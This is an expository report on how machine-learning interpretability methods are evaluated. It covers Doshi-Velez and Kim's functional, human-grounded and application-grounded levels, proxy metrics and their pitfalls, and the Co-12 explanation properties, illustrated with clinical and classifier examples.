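# Levels of Interpretability Evaluation: Proxy Metrics, Simplified Human Tasks and Real Applications

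## What an interpretability method claims and why the claim is hard to test

Interpretability in machine learning is the ability to present a model's workings or decisions in terms that a person can understand. This definition follows *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), which sorted tests of interpretability into three levels, from computed scores to trials in real work. Some researchers distinguish interpretability from explainability, but they disagree about the difference. This report treats the two words as synonyms, as does *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022), a review of several hundred papers.

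A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers. During training, a program runs the model on many examples and adjusts the numbers until the outputs are close to the desired answers. Given a new input x, such as a patient's record, the trained model f returns a prediction f(x), such as the probability that the patient has the flu. Large models contain billions of adjustable numbers, and a person who reads them learns almost nothing about why the model made a particular prediction. An explanation method is any procedure that produces an account of either a single prediction (a local explanation) or the whole model (a global explanation).

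### A ranking, a rule list and a labelled feature

A feature ranking lists the parts of an input that counted for or against a prediction. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives the example of a model that predicts flu, where the ranking shows sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The paper's method, LIME, makes thousands of altered copies of the input with some parts removed at random, runs the model on each copy, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, with the copies most like the original counting most. LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L measures how badly g imitates the original model f near the input, π sets what counts as near, and Ω measures how complicated g is. The explanation consists of the weights in g, which describe f accurately only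 to the extent that g behaves like f near the input.

A rule list is a chain of if-then statements that a reader follows from the top. In *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis*, Letham, Rudin and colleagues (2015) learned one from the passenger records of the Titanic. It gives adult men a 21% chance of survival, then anyone else in third class 44%, then anyone else in first class 96%, and all remaining passengers 88%. The list is itself the model, so the explanation always matches the model, but that does not guarantee that people can follow it. Four lines are easy, but in the tutorial *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Kim and Doshi-Velez (2017) showed a conference audience a list of thirteen lines, along with decision trees to trace by clapping and stomping. They then asked which feature mattered most in the last tree, which had dozens of branches.

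A labelled internal feature comes from inside a neural network, a model made of layers of simple connected units. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) studied Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet using a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to represent the model's internal activity as a few active features out of millions. One feature became active at mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese, Russian and other languages, and at a picture of it, so the researchers labelled it as the Golden Gate Bridge feature. When they amplified the feature and asked the model about its physical form, it described itself as the bridge (Anthropic, *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model*, 2024). More recently, Anthropic has trained Claude to turn its internal activity directly into readable text.

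The ranking is a claim about what drove a prediction, and the label is a claim about what a pattern of activity represents. Either claim can be false. A rule list that is itself the model can't misdescribe the model, but calling it interpretable is still a claim that its readers can understand it.

### Why people ask for explanations

Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that some systems, such as ad servers, postal-code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance, don't need explanations, because mistakes do little harm or long use has shown the system to be dependable. In their account, the need for explanation comes from incompleteness, which means that people want something from the system that nobody has managed to write into its objective, the quantity that training pushes up or down. They distinguish this from uncertainty, such as the uncertainty in an estimate of a missile's position, which engineers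 can quantify and calculate with. Incompleteness leaves a bias of unknown size that more data will not remove.

Safety is the clearest example, since nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail. Fairness is another. A bank can bar its loan model from using a protected attribute, but its idea of fair treatment may be too abstract to code, and the data may hold biases nobody thought to look for. An objective can also be a poor substitute for the real goal, as when a clinical system optimises cholesterol control and ignores whether patients will keep to the treatment. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) makes a similar argument from evaluation scores. The usual scores need only predictions and true answers, so a person who also asks for an interpretation presumably wants something those scores don't measure.

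The standard illustration comes from a mid-1990s project that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that on one dataset a neural network scored 0.86 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of patients by risk. Logistic regression, an older method that gives each feature a single readable weight, scored 0.77. A third system was less accurate than the network but produced readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

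The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A model that used this pattern to decide whom to send home would have turned away people who especially needed hospital care. The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern from the same data. They knew several ways to correct it, but they could not find out what else the network had learned. For example, it might have rated pregnant women as low risk because they, too, received aggressive treatment. The researchers therefore used logistic regression, where they could correct the asthma weight by hand.

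Two decades later Caruana and colleagues trained a new model on one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients. Its prediction is a sum of terms, each of which a doctor can inspect as a graph. The asthma pattern turned up again. The model also showed two patterns that the original study had missed, in which chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk of death. The researchers suspected that these patients, like those with asthma, had received earlier and more aggressive care, and recommended further investigation.

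Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023), in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, argue that most retellings misidentify what went wrong. The data could be used to estimate how likely a patient was to survive with the usual hospital care, but users wanted to know how likely the patient was to survive if sent home. The original researchers had stated their assumption that the two probabilities would be close for low-risk patients, but it failed for asthma. On this reading, changing the asthma weight corrects one visible error but leaves the model estimating the wrong probability. That seems right, and it limits what the case can show about interpretability. The readable rule let people notice a strange pattern, which is very valuable, but they needed to know how hospitals treat asthma to understand it.

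### Why accuracy has a test and interpretability has none

To measure accuracy, a researcher holds back part of the data, runs the model on it and counts how often the prediction f(x) equals the recorded answer y. Anyone with the same data can repeat the count or use it to compare two models. Explanations can't be checked this way because there is no record of the true reasons behind a neural network's predictions. If there were, explanation methods would be unnecessary. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, conclude that human judges cannot supply these reasons either. Nauta and colleagues found no agreed way of evaluating explanations, and Doshi-Velez and Kim thought much of the practice came down to "you'll know it when you see it".

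The test for accuracy also has faults. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. It got 94% of the held-back posts right, but only 57.3% of the web pages they collected afterwards, where random guessing would score 50%. They trained a second version after removing many features that would not carry over to other texts. It scored lower on the held-back posts (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%), so anyone relying on the standard test would have chosen the worse classifier. The researchers could discover this by gathering new labelled pages and measuring accuracy again, but explanations usually have no correct labels to be checked against.

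One way around this difficulty is to test a method on models whose important features are already known. Ribeiro and colleagues trained simple models that used at most ten features for any input, and LIME recovered more than 90% of those features. This is evidence about models that a person could have read without help. Extending the result to a large neural network requires a further assumption that the experiment cannot test.

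### Why examples that look right prove little

Authors often support an interpretability method with anecdotal evidence, which means showing a few chosen explanations that look reasonable without measuring anything. They can pick examples that flatter the method. Choosing examples at random would prevent this, but it would leave a more serious problem, which is that readers judge an explanation by their own idea of how to do the task, and the model may do it quite differently.

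Saliency maps, which highlight the pixels an explanation method rates as important to a classification, are one example of how this goes wrong. Nauta and colleagues cite work by Adebayo and others showing that these maps can look very much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using the classifier. Someone who sees a bird's outline highlighted may conclude that the model recognised the bird by its shape, even though an edge detector could produce much the same outline from the photograph alone.

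Judging explanations by appearance can also lead readers to reject accurate ones. LIME's explanations of the 94% classifier gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion, so a reader judging by appearance would have rated the method poorly. But "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class, which made the word a strong predictor of that class in the training data. The explanation looked odd because the model was flawed. A faulty explanation method can also produce odd explanations, and a reader cannot tell the two cases apart just by looking at the explanation.

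Ribeiro and colleagues got a more informative result by planting the flaw themselves, so that they knew the right diagnosis. They trained a classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood on snow and no husky did, then showed its predictions to 27 graduate students with some training in machine learning. Before seeing explanations of the predictions, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The same students answered both times and there was no comparison group, so a second look at the pictures may account for part of the change.

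Labels on internal features have a similar weakness when they are based on the inputs that activate a feature most strongly. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that most of the time the bridge feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. The amplification experiment is better evidence than a collection of examples because it shows that the feature can change what the model writes, but it does not show that the label fits the feature's weaker, more typical activity.

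### Faithfulness, plausibility and two kinds of validity

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes. Jacovi and Goldberg argue for treating it as a matter of degree, because every explanation simplifies the model, and a determined critic will nearly always find an input on which the explanation fails. They propose asking whether a method is faithful enough to be useful for a given model, task or range of inputs.

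Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to people. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) states that an explanation can be plausible regardless of whether it is faithful or whether the model was correct. A text generator trained on human-written explanations will tend to produce plausible ones, but these may not match the model's computation.

Confusing a persuasive explanation with a faithful one can do harm. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the persuasive explanation accompanying it for the model's reasoning. They also invent a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, although the highlights reveal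 nothing about how the model works. Better decisions therefore do not establish that an explanation is faithful. Such a system might satisfy someone who only wants good decisions, but it would mislead an auditor trying to find out what the model had learned.

Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures what it is meant to measure. If a researcher uses the number of rules in a list to measure how understandable the list is, the construct validity of that measure depends on whether people understand shorter lists better.

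External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the study, with other people, data and tasks. Lasko and colleagues describe clinical prediction models that work well at one hospital and perform almost at random at another. A study in which online workers read explanations of newsgroup posts may likewise fail to predict what doctors would do with explanations of a diagnosis.

### The several meanings of "proxy task"

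The literature uses "proxy task" for at least three different things. Doshi-Velez and Kim use it for evaluation without people, where a formal quantity such as a model's sparsity stands in for the quality of an explanation. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) uses it for artificial exercises given to study participants, such as guessing what a model will output. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which studies the internal computations of neural networks, uses it for an objective task that gives feedback on progress towards a real goal. The team recommends such tasks in *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* (2025) to guard against researchers fooling themselves.

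The statement "the method did well on a proxy task" can refer to a computed score, an experiment with volunteers or a practical trial. In this report, a proxy metric is a computed stand-in for explanation quality, and a simplified task is an artificial exercise for participants. A downstream task is a practical job, such as detecting or changing a model's behaviour, on which an interpretability method competes with other ways of doing it. The term "proxy task" appears only where an author's wording matters.

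## The three levels as Doshi-Velez and Kim defined them

In a 2016 workshop talk, *Why Interpretability*, Doshi-Velez compared wanting interpretability to wanting "good predictions". Both are reasonable goals, but nobody can test for good predictions without first choosing a measure, such as the average number of errors or the share of sick patients a model correctly identifies. The talk was joint work with Kim, and the scheme they published the next year offers similar choices for interpretability. In *A Roadmap for a Rigorous Science of Interpretability*, an early version of their paper, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) modelled the scheme on how researchers already test machine learning. Someone who builds a classifier for astronomers has to show that it identifies stars correctly, while someone who proposes a general method tests it on many standard datasets.

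An invented example shows how the levels differ. Suppose a hospital has a model that estimates a pneumonia patient's risk of dying, and the model is this rule list:

- If the patient is over 80 and takes more than 30 breaths a minute, the risk is 25%.
- Otherwise, if systolic blood pressure is below 90, the risk is 18%.
- Otherwise, if the patient has heart failure, the risk is 9%.
- Otherwise, the risk is 2%.

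Doctors read the list together with its prediction and decide whether to admit the patient.

### Application-grounded evaluation

In an application-grounded evaluation, researchers measure how well the intended users do the job that the explanation is supposed to help with. Doshi-Velez and Kim summarise this as "real humans, real tasks". The measure depends on the job, and might be the number of errors people find, the new facts they discover or the amount of discrimination they prevent. For the rule list, researchers would compare the admission decisions of doctors who see it with those of doctors who see only the predicted risk. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend this level to anyone with a concrete application in mind, because it directly tests whether the system does what it is meant to do.

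Later summaries often simplify the definition. For example, *Interpretable Machine Learning: Moving From Mythos to Diagnostics* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes studies with actual tasks as application-grounded and studies with simplified tasks as human-grounded. In the original scheme, an experiment in which experts do a simpler or partial version of their job is still application-grounded. A study would qualify if doctors spent an hour reviewing old records and deciding which patients they would have admitted, even though their answers would not affect any patient's care. Doshi-Velez and Kim allowed this because more experts are willing to take part in shorter sessions.

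Doshi-Velez and Kim also called for comparing a system's explanations with explanations written by people. For example, an experienced doctor could write a short note on why each patient is or isn't in danger, and other doctors could use the notes to make their decisions. If the rule list improved decisions by 2 percentage points and the notes improved them by 10, the list would help, but much less than the notes. A study that compared the list only with no explanation would not show this difference.

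### Human-grounded evaluation

A human-grounded evaluation also uses people, but usually lay people, who do a simplified task that should keep the essence of the application. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend it when experts are hard to recruit, or when the question is general, such as which explanations people understand best under severe time pressure. They suggest three exercises. In binary forced choice, participants see two explanations and pick the better one. In forward simulation, they see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and say what would have to change for the model to give a different one.

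For example, a 70-year-old with heart failure might breathe 34 times a minute and have a blood pressure of 85. The patient's age keeps the first rule from applying, but the second applies, so the right answer in forward simulation is 18%. A counterfactual question might ask what would lower the prediction to 2%. Raising the blood pressure alone would lower it only to 9%, because the heart failure rule would then apply. A participant therefore has to change both the blood pressure and the heart failure, which requires following the list further than forward simulation does.

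Participants get a point for matching the model, whether or not the model is right about the patient. Doshi-Velez and Kim intended this, since they wanted a score that depends only on the quality of the explanation. But it also prevents these exercises from revealing some important faults. If the list also contained the rule from the 1990s pneumonia project that asthma lowers the risk, online participants could apply it and score full marks, while a doctor would be much more likely to object.

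### Functionally grounded evaluation

A functionally grounded evaluation uses no human participants. Researchers choose a formal definition of interpretability, such as a short list of rules, and calculate how well a model meets it. They might have a program search for the list g with the lowest value of error(g) + λ × length(g), where error is the share of wrong predictions, length is the number of rules, and λ is the penalty for each rule. With λ = 0.01, adding a rule lowers the total only if it reduces the error rate by more than one percentage point. The search can be difficult because rules come in whole numbers, so the program can't improve the list through the gradual adjustments used to train a neural network.

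Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this level most appropriate after experiments with people had validated the type of model or the quantity being optimised. Their examples were a more accurate version of a model that people had already shown they could interpret, and a model that is sparser (uses fewer features) than its rivals, where experiments with people had already shown that sparsity helps. They also accepted computed scores when a method was too immature to try on people or when experiments on people would be unethical.

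### Cost and validity

In their tutorial, Kim and Doshi-Velez ranked the levels from low cost and low validity to high cost and high validity, and called the middle level "cognition-based". The table applies their ranking to the pneumonia list. The amounts are rough estimates and exclude the researchers' salaries.

| Level | Question about the rule list | People needed | Likely cost | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
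| Functionally grounded | Is it shorter than a rival list that predicts equally well? | One programmer | A few hours of computing | Low |
| Human-grounded | Can people apply it quickly and correctly? | 100 lay participants, after exclusions | About $1,500 | Middle |
| Application-grounded, partial task | Do doctors make better decisions about old cases with it? | 20 doctors, and others to write the comparison notes | At least $3,000, plus ethical approval | High |
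| Application-grounded, full task | Do doctors make better decisions about current patients with it? | A hospital's staff and hundreds of patients | Probably hundreds of thousands of dollars, over months or years | High |

The estimate for lay participants comes from two studies. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, paid online workers $6 for a survey that took most of them 20 to 40 minutes. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, recruited 900 people online and kept 367, mainly because the others got practice questions wrong. At that rate, a study would need to recruit about 245 people to get 100 usable participants. The figure for the partial task assumes doctors cost $150 an hour.

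The ratings in the validity column are Kim and Doshi-Velez's judgements, not measurements. They rated computed scores low because such a score may have nothing to do with what users need. A researcher can easily show that one model uses 5 features and another 10, but this doesn't establish that the first would save more patients. They also pointed out that application-based evaluation, besides being costly, produces results that are hard to compare. If one method helps doctors admit the right patients and another helps loan officers find unfair refusals, the two studies don't show which method is better.

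### Matching the evaluation to the claim

Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that the type of evaluation should match the claim, so not every researcher needs to run a trial with experts. They compare a mismatch to a paper about reliability that reports only accuracy. If a researcher claims that a new algorithm finds shorter rule lists than older algorithms at the same accuracy, a functionally grounded evaluation is enough, because the claim is about length and accuracy. A claim that people in a hurry make fewer mistakes with a four-line rule list than with an equally accurate decision tree needs a human-grounded experiment. A claim that the list helps doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit needs an application-grounded evaluation.

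Doshi-Velez and Kim also accept a human-grounded experiment as support for a claim about an application if the task is closely related to the real one, but they don't define how close it must be. A researcher could test the pneumonia list on medical students reading written cases and argue that this was close enough, and readers couldn't tell from the rule alone whether the researcher was right.

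### Three links between the levels

A researcher who can only afford a computed score would still like to know what it implies for doctors. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted results at each level to inform work at the others, and they posed three open questions:

- Which proxies are best for which real applications? This would link computed scores to real work. For the pneumonia list, researchers would have to find out whether doctors with shorter lists make better decisions.
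- What must a simplified task preserve from the real one? This would link experiments on lay people to real work. If doctors have two minutes per patient, an exercise without a time limit may favour the wrong explanations.
- Which features of an explanation should a proxy measure? This would link experiments on lay people to computed scores. Participants' mistakes might depend on the number of rules, for example, or on the number of conditions in each rule.

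Chen and colleagues argue that a good score on a proxy metric is not conclusive evidence of usefulness until someone has answered the first question by establishing a direct link between that metric and the intended use. They recommend that researchers who test several methods on a practical problem also check whether the methods' earlier scores correlated with success on that problem.

### A matrix of tasks and methods

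Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed answering these questions from data, using a large table. Each row would be a real task, each column a method, and each cell a measure of how well people performed that task with that method. One cell might record how well a decision tree fewer than four levels deep helped doctors identify pneumonia in American patients under 30. A program could then look for a few hidden factors that account for the pattern of scores. Film recommendation systems use the same technique to predict a viewer's rating of a film from other ratings.

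The simplest version has one factor. It gives each task t a number a(t) and each method m a number b(m), and predicts that the score will be a(t) × b(m). Suppose that on task 1, method A scores 0.8 and method B scores 0.4, and that on task 2, method A scores 0.6 and nobody has tried method B. Setting a(1) = 1 gives b(A) = 0.8 and b(B) = 0.4. Method A's score on task 2 then gives a(2) = 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75, so the predicted score for method B on task 2 is 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3.

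This calculation assumes that if method A is twice as good as method B on one task, it is twice as good on all of them. The best method for a doctor with two minutes would then also be the best for an auditor with a month. Doshi-Velez and Kim expected tasks to differ in the explanations they require, and a model needs at least two factors to represent this. With two factors, each score is the sum of two products, a₁(t) × b₁(m) + a₂(t) × b₂(m). The three known scores in the example are then compatible with any value in the fourth cell, so researchers need much more data. A two-factor model of ten tasks and ten methods has 36 independent numbers, so researchers would have to fill at least 36 of the 100 cells, and more in practice because every measurement contains some error.

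Each cell requires a study of a real application, and Doshi-Velez and Kim acknowledged that this would be expensive. They proposed public collections of tasks, each linked to experts who had agreed to evaluate methods for pay. One collection might contain clinical cases in which the model has the patient's record but lacks some of the doctor's information. Another might contain loan decisions for lawyers to check for discrimination.

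The calculation also wouldn't show what the factors represent. Researchers would have to look at the tasks with similar numbers, guess what they have in common, and test the guess. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested using cheaper human-grounded experiments for these tests.

### The hypothesised factors

They offered some guesses, beginning with four ways tasks might differ. The first is whether the user wants to understand a general pattern, such as what governs the formation of galaxies, or a single decision, such as a refused loan. The second is which part of the problem is incompletely specified, and how badly. For example, someone checking a self-driving car may have an exact list of dangerous sensor readings to try, or only the broad aim of safe driving in cities. The other two are the time available and the user's expertise. Preventing a medical error at the bedside may therefore resemble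 moderating social media posts, because both involve a quick decision about a single case.

Their five guesses about methods rely on the idea of a cognitive chunk, which they define as a basic unit of an explanation. The term comes from psychology. Lage and colleagues illustrate it with the letters CIAFBINSA, which are easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA. The factors are:

- the form of the chunks, which could be raw measurements, broader concepts such as "neurological disorder", or typical examples;
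- the number of chunks;
- compositionality, or whether the explanation builds larger units out of smaller ones;
- how the chunks combine, for instance whether raising one of them always raises the prediction;
- how the explanation expresses uncertainty, and how well people understand it.

Doshi-Velez and Kim asked researchers to report in every paper the relevant factors, the level of evaluation and what is incomplete about the problem, so that others could find comparable work. The classification of these factors was still unsettled. The paper treats the user's expertise as a property of the task, while elsewhere Kim and Doshi-Velez listed "audience training" among the properties of the method.

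Lage and colleagues, who included both Doshi-Velez and Kim, tested some of the method factors. Their participants used sets of rules to recommend food or medicine to imaginary aliens, a subject on which nobody has prior knowledge. The researchers used "chunk" more narrowly, to mean a newly defined concept, such as "unstable" defined as "low blood pressure or fast breathing". Each additional concept slowed correct answers by about 6 seconds, and each additional line by about 1 second. Repeating the same terms in several rules had no statistically significant effect. People took roughly 8 seconds longer in the food experiment and 13 seconds longer in the medicine one when a concept had its own name and definition than when the rules spelled it out each time. The researchers had expected named concepts to make people faster, but they may have slowed people down by making them search more of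 the page.

These results suggest that a proxy for interpretability should count new concepts as well as lines. But none of the variations significantly affected accuracy, perhaps because the researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed. The experiment also can't show that the same factors matter to a doctor, who already knows many of the concepts and has a real decision to make.

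### Attempts at something like the matrix

Nobody appears to have built the matrix with performance on real tasks in its cells, probably mainly because of the cost. Chen and colleagues drew a diagram with eight groups of technical aims at the top and practical uses at the bottom, with a cloud between them representing the connections that researchers had yet to establish. *Explanation from Specification* (Naik and Turán, 2020) takes a different approach, in which the designer asks users what kind of explanation they need and then tries to build it. A chemist, for instance, might ask for explanations in a language that describes parts of molecules. This could identify the important factors without a matrix, but it depends on users knowing what would help them.

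Liao and colleagues, again including Doshi-Velez, filled a similar table by asking 35 experts on explainable AI and 32 online workers to rate the importance of 12 properties of explanations in up to six situations. Completeness averaged 4.28 out of 5 for auditing a model but 3.34 for making a decision with its help. The experts' ratings varied with the situation but did not differ significantly between applications such as lending and medical diagnosis. This fits the hypothesis that very different applications can have similar needs. However, the survey had only about seven experts per application, so it could easily have missed a difference. It also measured which properties people consider important, and those may not be the ones that improve their work.

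*iSee* (Wijekoon, Wiratunga and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a working system, with a library of past cases. Each case describes an AI system, its users, the combination of explanation methods they received and their feedback. When a designer enters a new system, the program finds the most similar cases and recommends methods from them, which is what Doshi-Velez and Kim hoped to do with the matrix. Most of the cases come from published papers. The outcomes are users' average ratings for learning, utility, fulfilment and engagement, so the library doesn't record whether the explanations helped people do their jobs better.

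## Evaluation without people: proxy metrics and lists of desirable properties

Some proxy metrics, such as the number of rules in a list, require only the explanation. Others require running the model, for instance to see whether deleting the words that the explanation rates as important changes its prediction.

### The condition on using a proxy

An argument from a proxy has two premises. For example, if list A has four rules and list B has nine, and people understand shorter lists better, then people will understand list A better. A program can check the first premise by counting the rules, but the second requires evidence from experiments with people. This is why Doshi-Velez and Kim generally wanted such experiments to validate a proxy before researchers relied on it.

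Such experiments validate a proxy for particular readers and a particular kind of explanation. Lage and colleagues found that extra lines slowed lay participants, which gives some support to counting lines as a proxy. This proxy may not suit doctors, since Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested that experts might prefer a larger model that confirms facts they know to a smaller, more opaque one.

They also asked how to compare a model that is sparse in features with one that is sparse in prototypes, which are typical examples. Suppose one model makes a prediction about a patient from five measurements and another compares the patient with three past cases. The second model uses fewer items, but each past case may contain a hundred measurements. Evidence that people prefer five features to ten doesn't help with this comparison.

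There are still good reasons to compute scores, several of which Nauta and colleagues collected from the literature. Small changes to a method's settings can produce thousands of different explanations, far more than volunteers could read. People also tend to favour simple explanations that match their expectations, so a study that asks for their opinions may penalise a method that describes the model accurately. This is a strong argument for computing faithfulness, which is a relation between an explanation and a model, but a weak one for computing understandability, which depends on who is reading the explanation.

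### Optimising a proxy that nobody has validated

Suppose 10% of pneumonia patients die, and a program searches for a rule list that predicts which ones will. As before, it looks for the list g that minimizes error(g) + 0.01 × length(g). The table shows three candidates with invented error rates.

| Candidate | Error | Lines | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four lines about age, breathing, blood pressure and heart failure | 0.08 | 4 | 0.12 |
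| "Every patient survives" | 0.10 | 1 | 0.11 |
| "If the weighted sum of these 12 measurements exceeds 51.6, the patient dies; otherwise the patient survives" | 0.07 | 2 | 0.09 |

The program ranks the weighted sum first, although no doctor could work it out at the bedside or relate it to anything they know about pneumonia. The runner-up is easy to understand but useless for deciding whom to admit, and the list that a doctor could use comes last.

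Proxy metrics are even easier to game when the explanation is separate from the model. Honegger (2018) notes in *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* that it is trivial to generate an easily understandable explanation with no connection to the data or the prediction. For example, a program that printed "because of the patient's age" for every patient would get an excellent score for length.

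The researcher could fix the formula by penalizing each measurement as well as each line, but the new formula would be another proxy that needs validation. The program might then produce explanations that use newly named concepts to keep both counts low, even though separately defined concepts slowed Lage and colleagues' participants.

Optimisation needs more than a general tendency for short lists to be clear. If P is the proxy, with low values supposedly better, and U is how well people understand a list, then P(g) < P(h) must imply U(g) > U(h) for any lists g and h that the program might compare. Experiments usually test lists that a person would consider reasonable, but the program searches all the lists it can build, including many that no experimenter would have thought to try.

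Sparsity can also mislead when every feature makes sense. If two blood tests nearly always agree, a program that penalises extra features will keep only one, and removing a few patients from the data may change which one it keeps. A doctor who reads either resulting model could wrongly conclude that the missing test is irrelevant. For this reason, Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning: definitions, methods, and applications*, advise against interpreting the weights of a sparse model if small changes to the data alter which features it uses.

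### Twelve properties instead of one score

One response is to measure several qualities separately, so that a researcher can't make a bad explanation look good by reporting a single high score. Nauta and colleagues drew twelve properties from the literature and called them the Co-12, since every name begins with "Co". The table lists each property with a metric that requires no study participants.

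| Group | Property | Meaning | Sample metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Correctness | How truthfully the explanation describes the model | Delete features from the most to the least important, and check that the output changes faster than with a random order |
| Content | Completeness | How much of the model's behaviour the explanation covers | Keep only the parts of the input that the explanation names, and check that the decision stays the same |
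| Content | Consistency | Whether identical inputs get identical explanations | Compare the explanations of two models that always give the same outputs |
| Content | Continuity | Whether similar inputs get similar explanations | Add a little noise to the input and measure how much the explanation changes |
| Content | Contrastivity | Whether the explanation separates this outcome from others | Measure the difference between the explanations for two possible classes |
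| Content | Covariate complexity | How understandable the features and their interactions are | Measure how consistently a feature matches one labelled concept, such as a bird's beak |
| Presentation | Compactness | How short the explanation is | Count its features or rules |
| Presentation | Composition | How clear its format and organisation are | Measure how closely an artificial example image resembles real photographs |
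| Presentation | Confidence | Whether it gives accurate information about certainty | Check whether the stated uncertainty matches the errors in the importance scores |
| User | Context | How relevant it is to the user's needs | Add up the cost to the user of making the changes it suggests |
| User | Coherence | How well it fits prior knowledge and beliefs | Measure the overlap between a highlighted area and an outline that a person drew |
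| User | Controllability | How far a user can correct or interact with it | Measure how much the explanation improves after a user's feedback |

Correctness is also called faithfulness, and coherence is also called plausibility. Completeness can mean either reasoning-completeness, which is how much of the model's internal computation an explanation describes, or output-completeness, which is how well the explanation accounts for the model's outputs. A decision tree that copies a neural network's predictions may score very well on output-completeness without describing any of the network's internal computation.

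The metrics for the user group are the least convincing, because they replace the user with assumptions about the user. To score context, for example, a developer assigns a difficulty score to each change that an explanation might suggest to a rejected loan applicant. Becoming younger gets an infinite score, and raising one's income by $50,000 gets a higher score than raising it by $5,000. These are sensible guesses, but applicants may find some changes much harder than the developer supposes.

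### Properties that pull apart

A hypothetical model shows how compactness and completeness conflict. It estimates a patient's risk of dying by starting at 2% and adding 10 percentage points for fast breathing, 8 for low blood pressure, 5 for heart failure and 3 for old age. It recommends admission at 15% or more. For a patient with all four factors, it estimates a risk of 28% and recommends admission.

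An explanation that names only fast breathing, with its 10 points, is correct and as compact as possible. To test whether it is also complete, an evaluator can keep only fast breathing, which should preserve the decision, or remove it, which should reverse the decision.

| Features in the explanation | Risk with only these features | Risk without them | Passes both tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast breathing | 12%, send home | 18%, admit | No |
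| Fast breathing and low blood pressure | 20%, admit | 10%, send home | Yes |
| All four | 28%, admit | 2%, send home | Yes |

How complete an explanation must be depends on the question. Two features are enough to explain the decision, but a doctor who wants to know why the risk is 28% rather than 20% needs all four. In an extreme example from Nauta and colleagues, an explanation of an image classification that highlights one relevant pixel may be correct but is probably incomplete. Highlighting the whole image would make the explanation complete, but it would probably be wrong about how much each pixel matters.

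Correctness and coherence can conflict too. In the experiment with wolves and huskies, a correct explanation of the flawed classifier highlights the snow. A metric that compares the highlighted area with the outline of the animal gives this explanation a low score. A developer who adjusted the explanation method to improve that score would hide the flaw.

Nauta and colleagues cite Herman's proposal to handle such conflicts by first making explanations correct and complete, and only then adapting them to people's abilities and preferences. This lets researchers know what they are giving up when they simplify, but it doesn't establish how much they should simplify.

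### Metrics that miss their property

A low or high score may also come from the way the metric works. Deleting features is a common test of correctness, but a photograph with a grey square in the middle may be unlike anything in the training data, so the model's output might change even if the hidden part was unimportant. Some researchers retrain the model on altered pictures, which solves this problem but tests a different model from the one they wanted to explain. Others fill the gap with realistic content, but the result then depends partly on what they put there.

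Another test randomizes the model's weights and checks whether the explanation changes. An explanation that stays the same can't be describing what the model learned, but passing the test doesn't prove that an explanation is correct.

Fidelity, which researchers often report, is even easier to misread. It is the share of inputs on which a simple model makes the same prediction as the complex one it is supposed to explain. Nauta and colleagues argue that this doesn't measure correctness, because two models can reach the same answer in different ways. They cite a theoretical result by Anders and others that for any classifier, one can construct another with the same outputs on all the data but arbitrarily manipulated explanations.

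### Other lists of properties

Murdoch and colleagues use only three criteria. Predictive accuracy is how well the model captures the patterns in the data, descriptive accuracy is how well the interpretation captures what the model learned, and relevancy is whether the interpretation gives a particular audience insight into its problem. The Co-12 don't include predictive accuracy, but it is useful when the aim is to learn about the world, because even a perfect description of a bad pneumonia model teaches a doctor little about pneumonia. The two kinds of accuracy often conflict, since a simple model is easier to describe but may fit complicated data poorly.

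Relevancy has no single computed score. In genomics, for example, a patient, a doctor, a biologist and a statistician may each want something different from the same model. Relevancy also affects how to balance the other criteria. Murdoch and colleagues suggest that someone auditing a model for fairness may care more about descriptive accuracy, while an engineer may use interpretation only to improve predictions.

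Sokol and Flach (2019), in *Explainability Fact Sheets*, proposed a standard document to accompany every explanation method, and wrote one for LIME as an example. It has five headings:

- functional requirements, such as the models and data the method works with and how long it takes to run;
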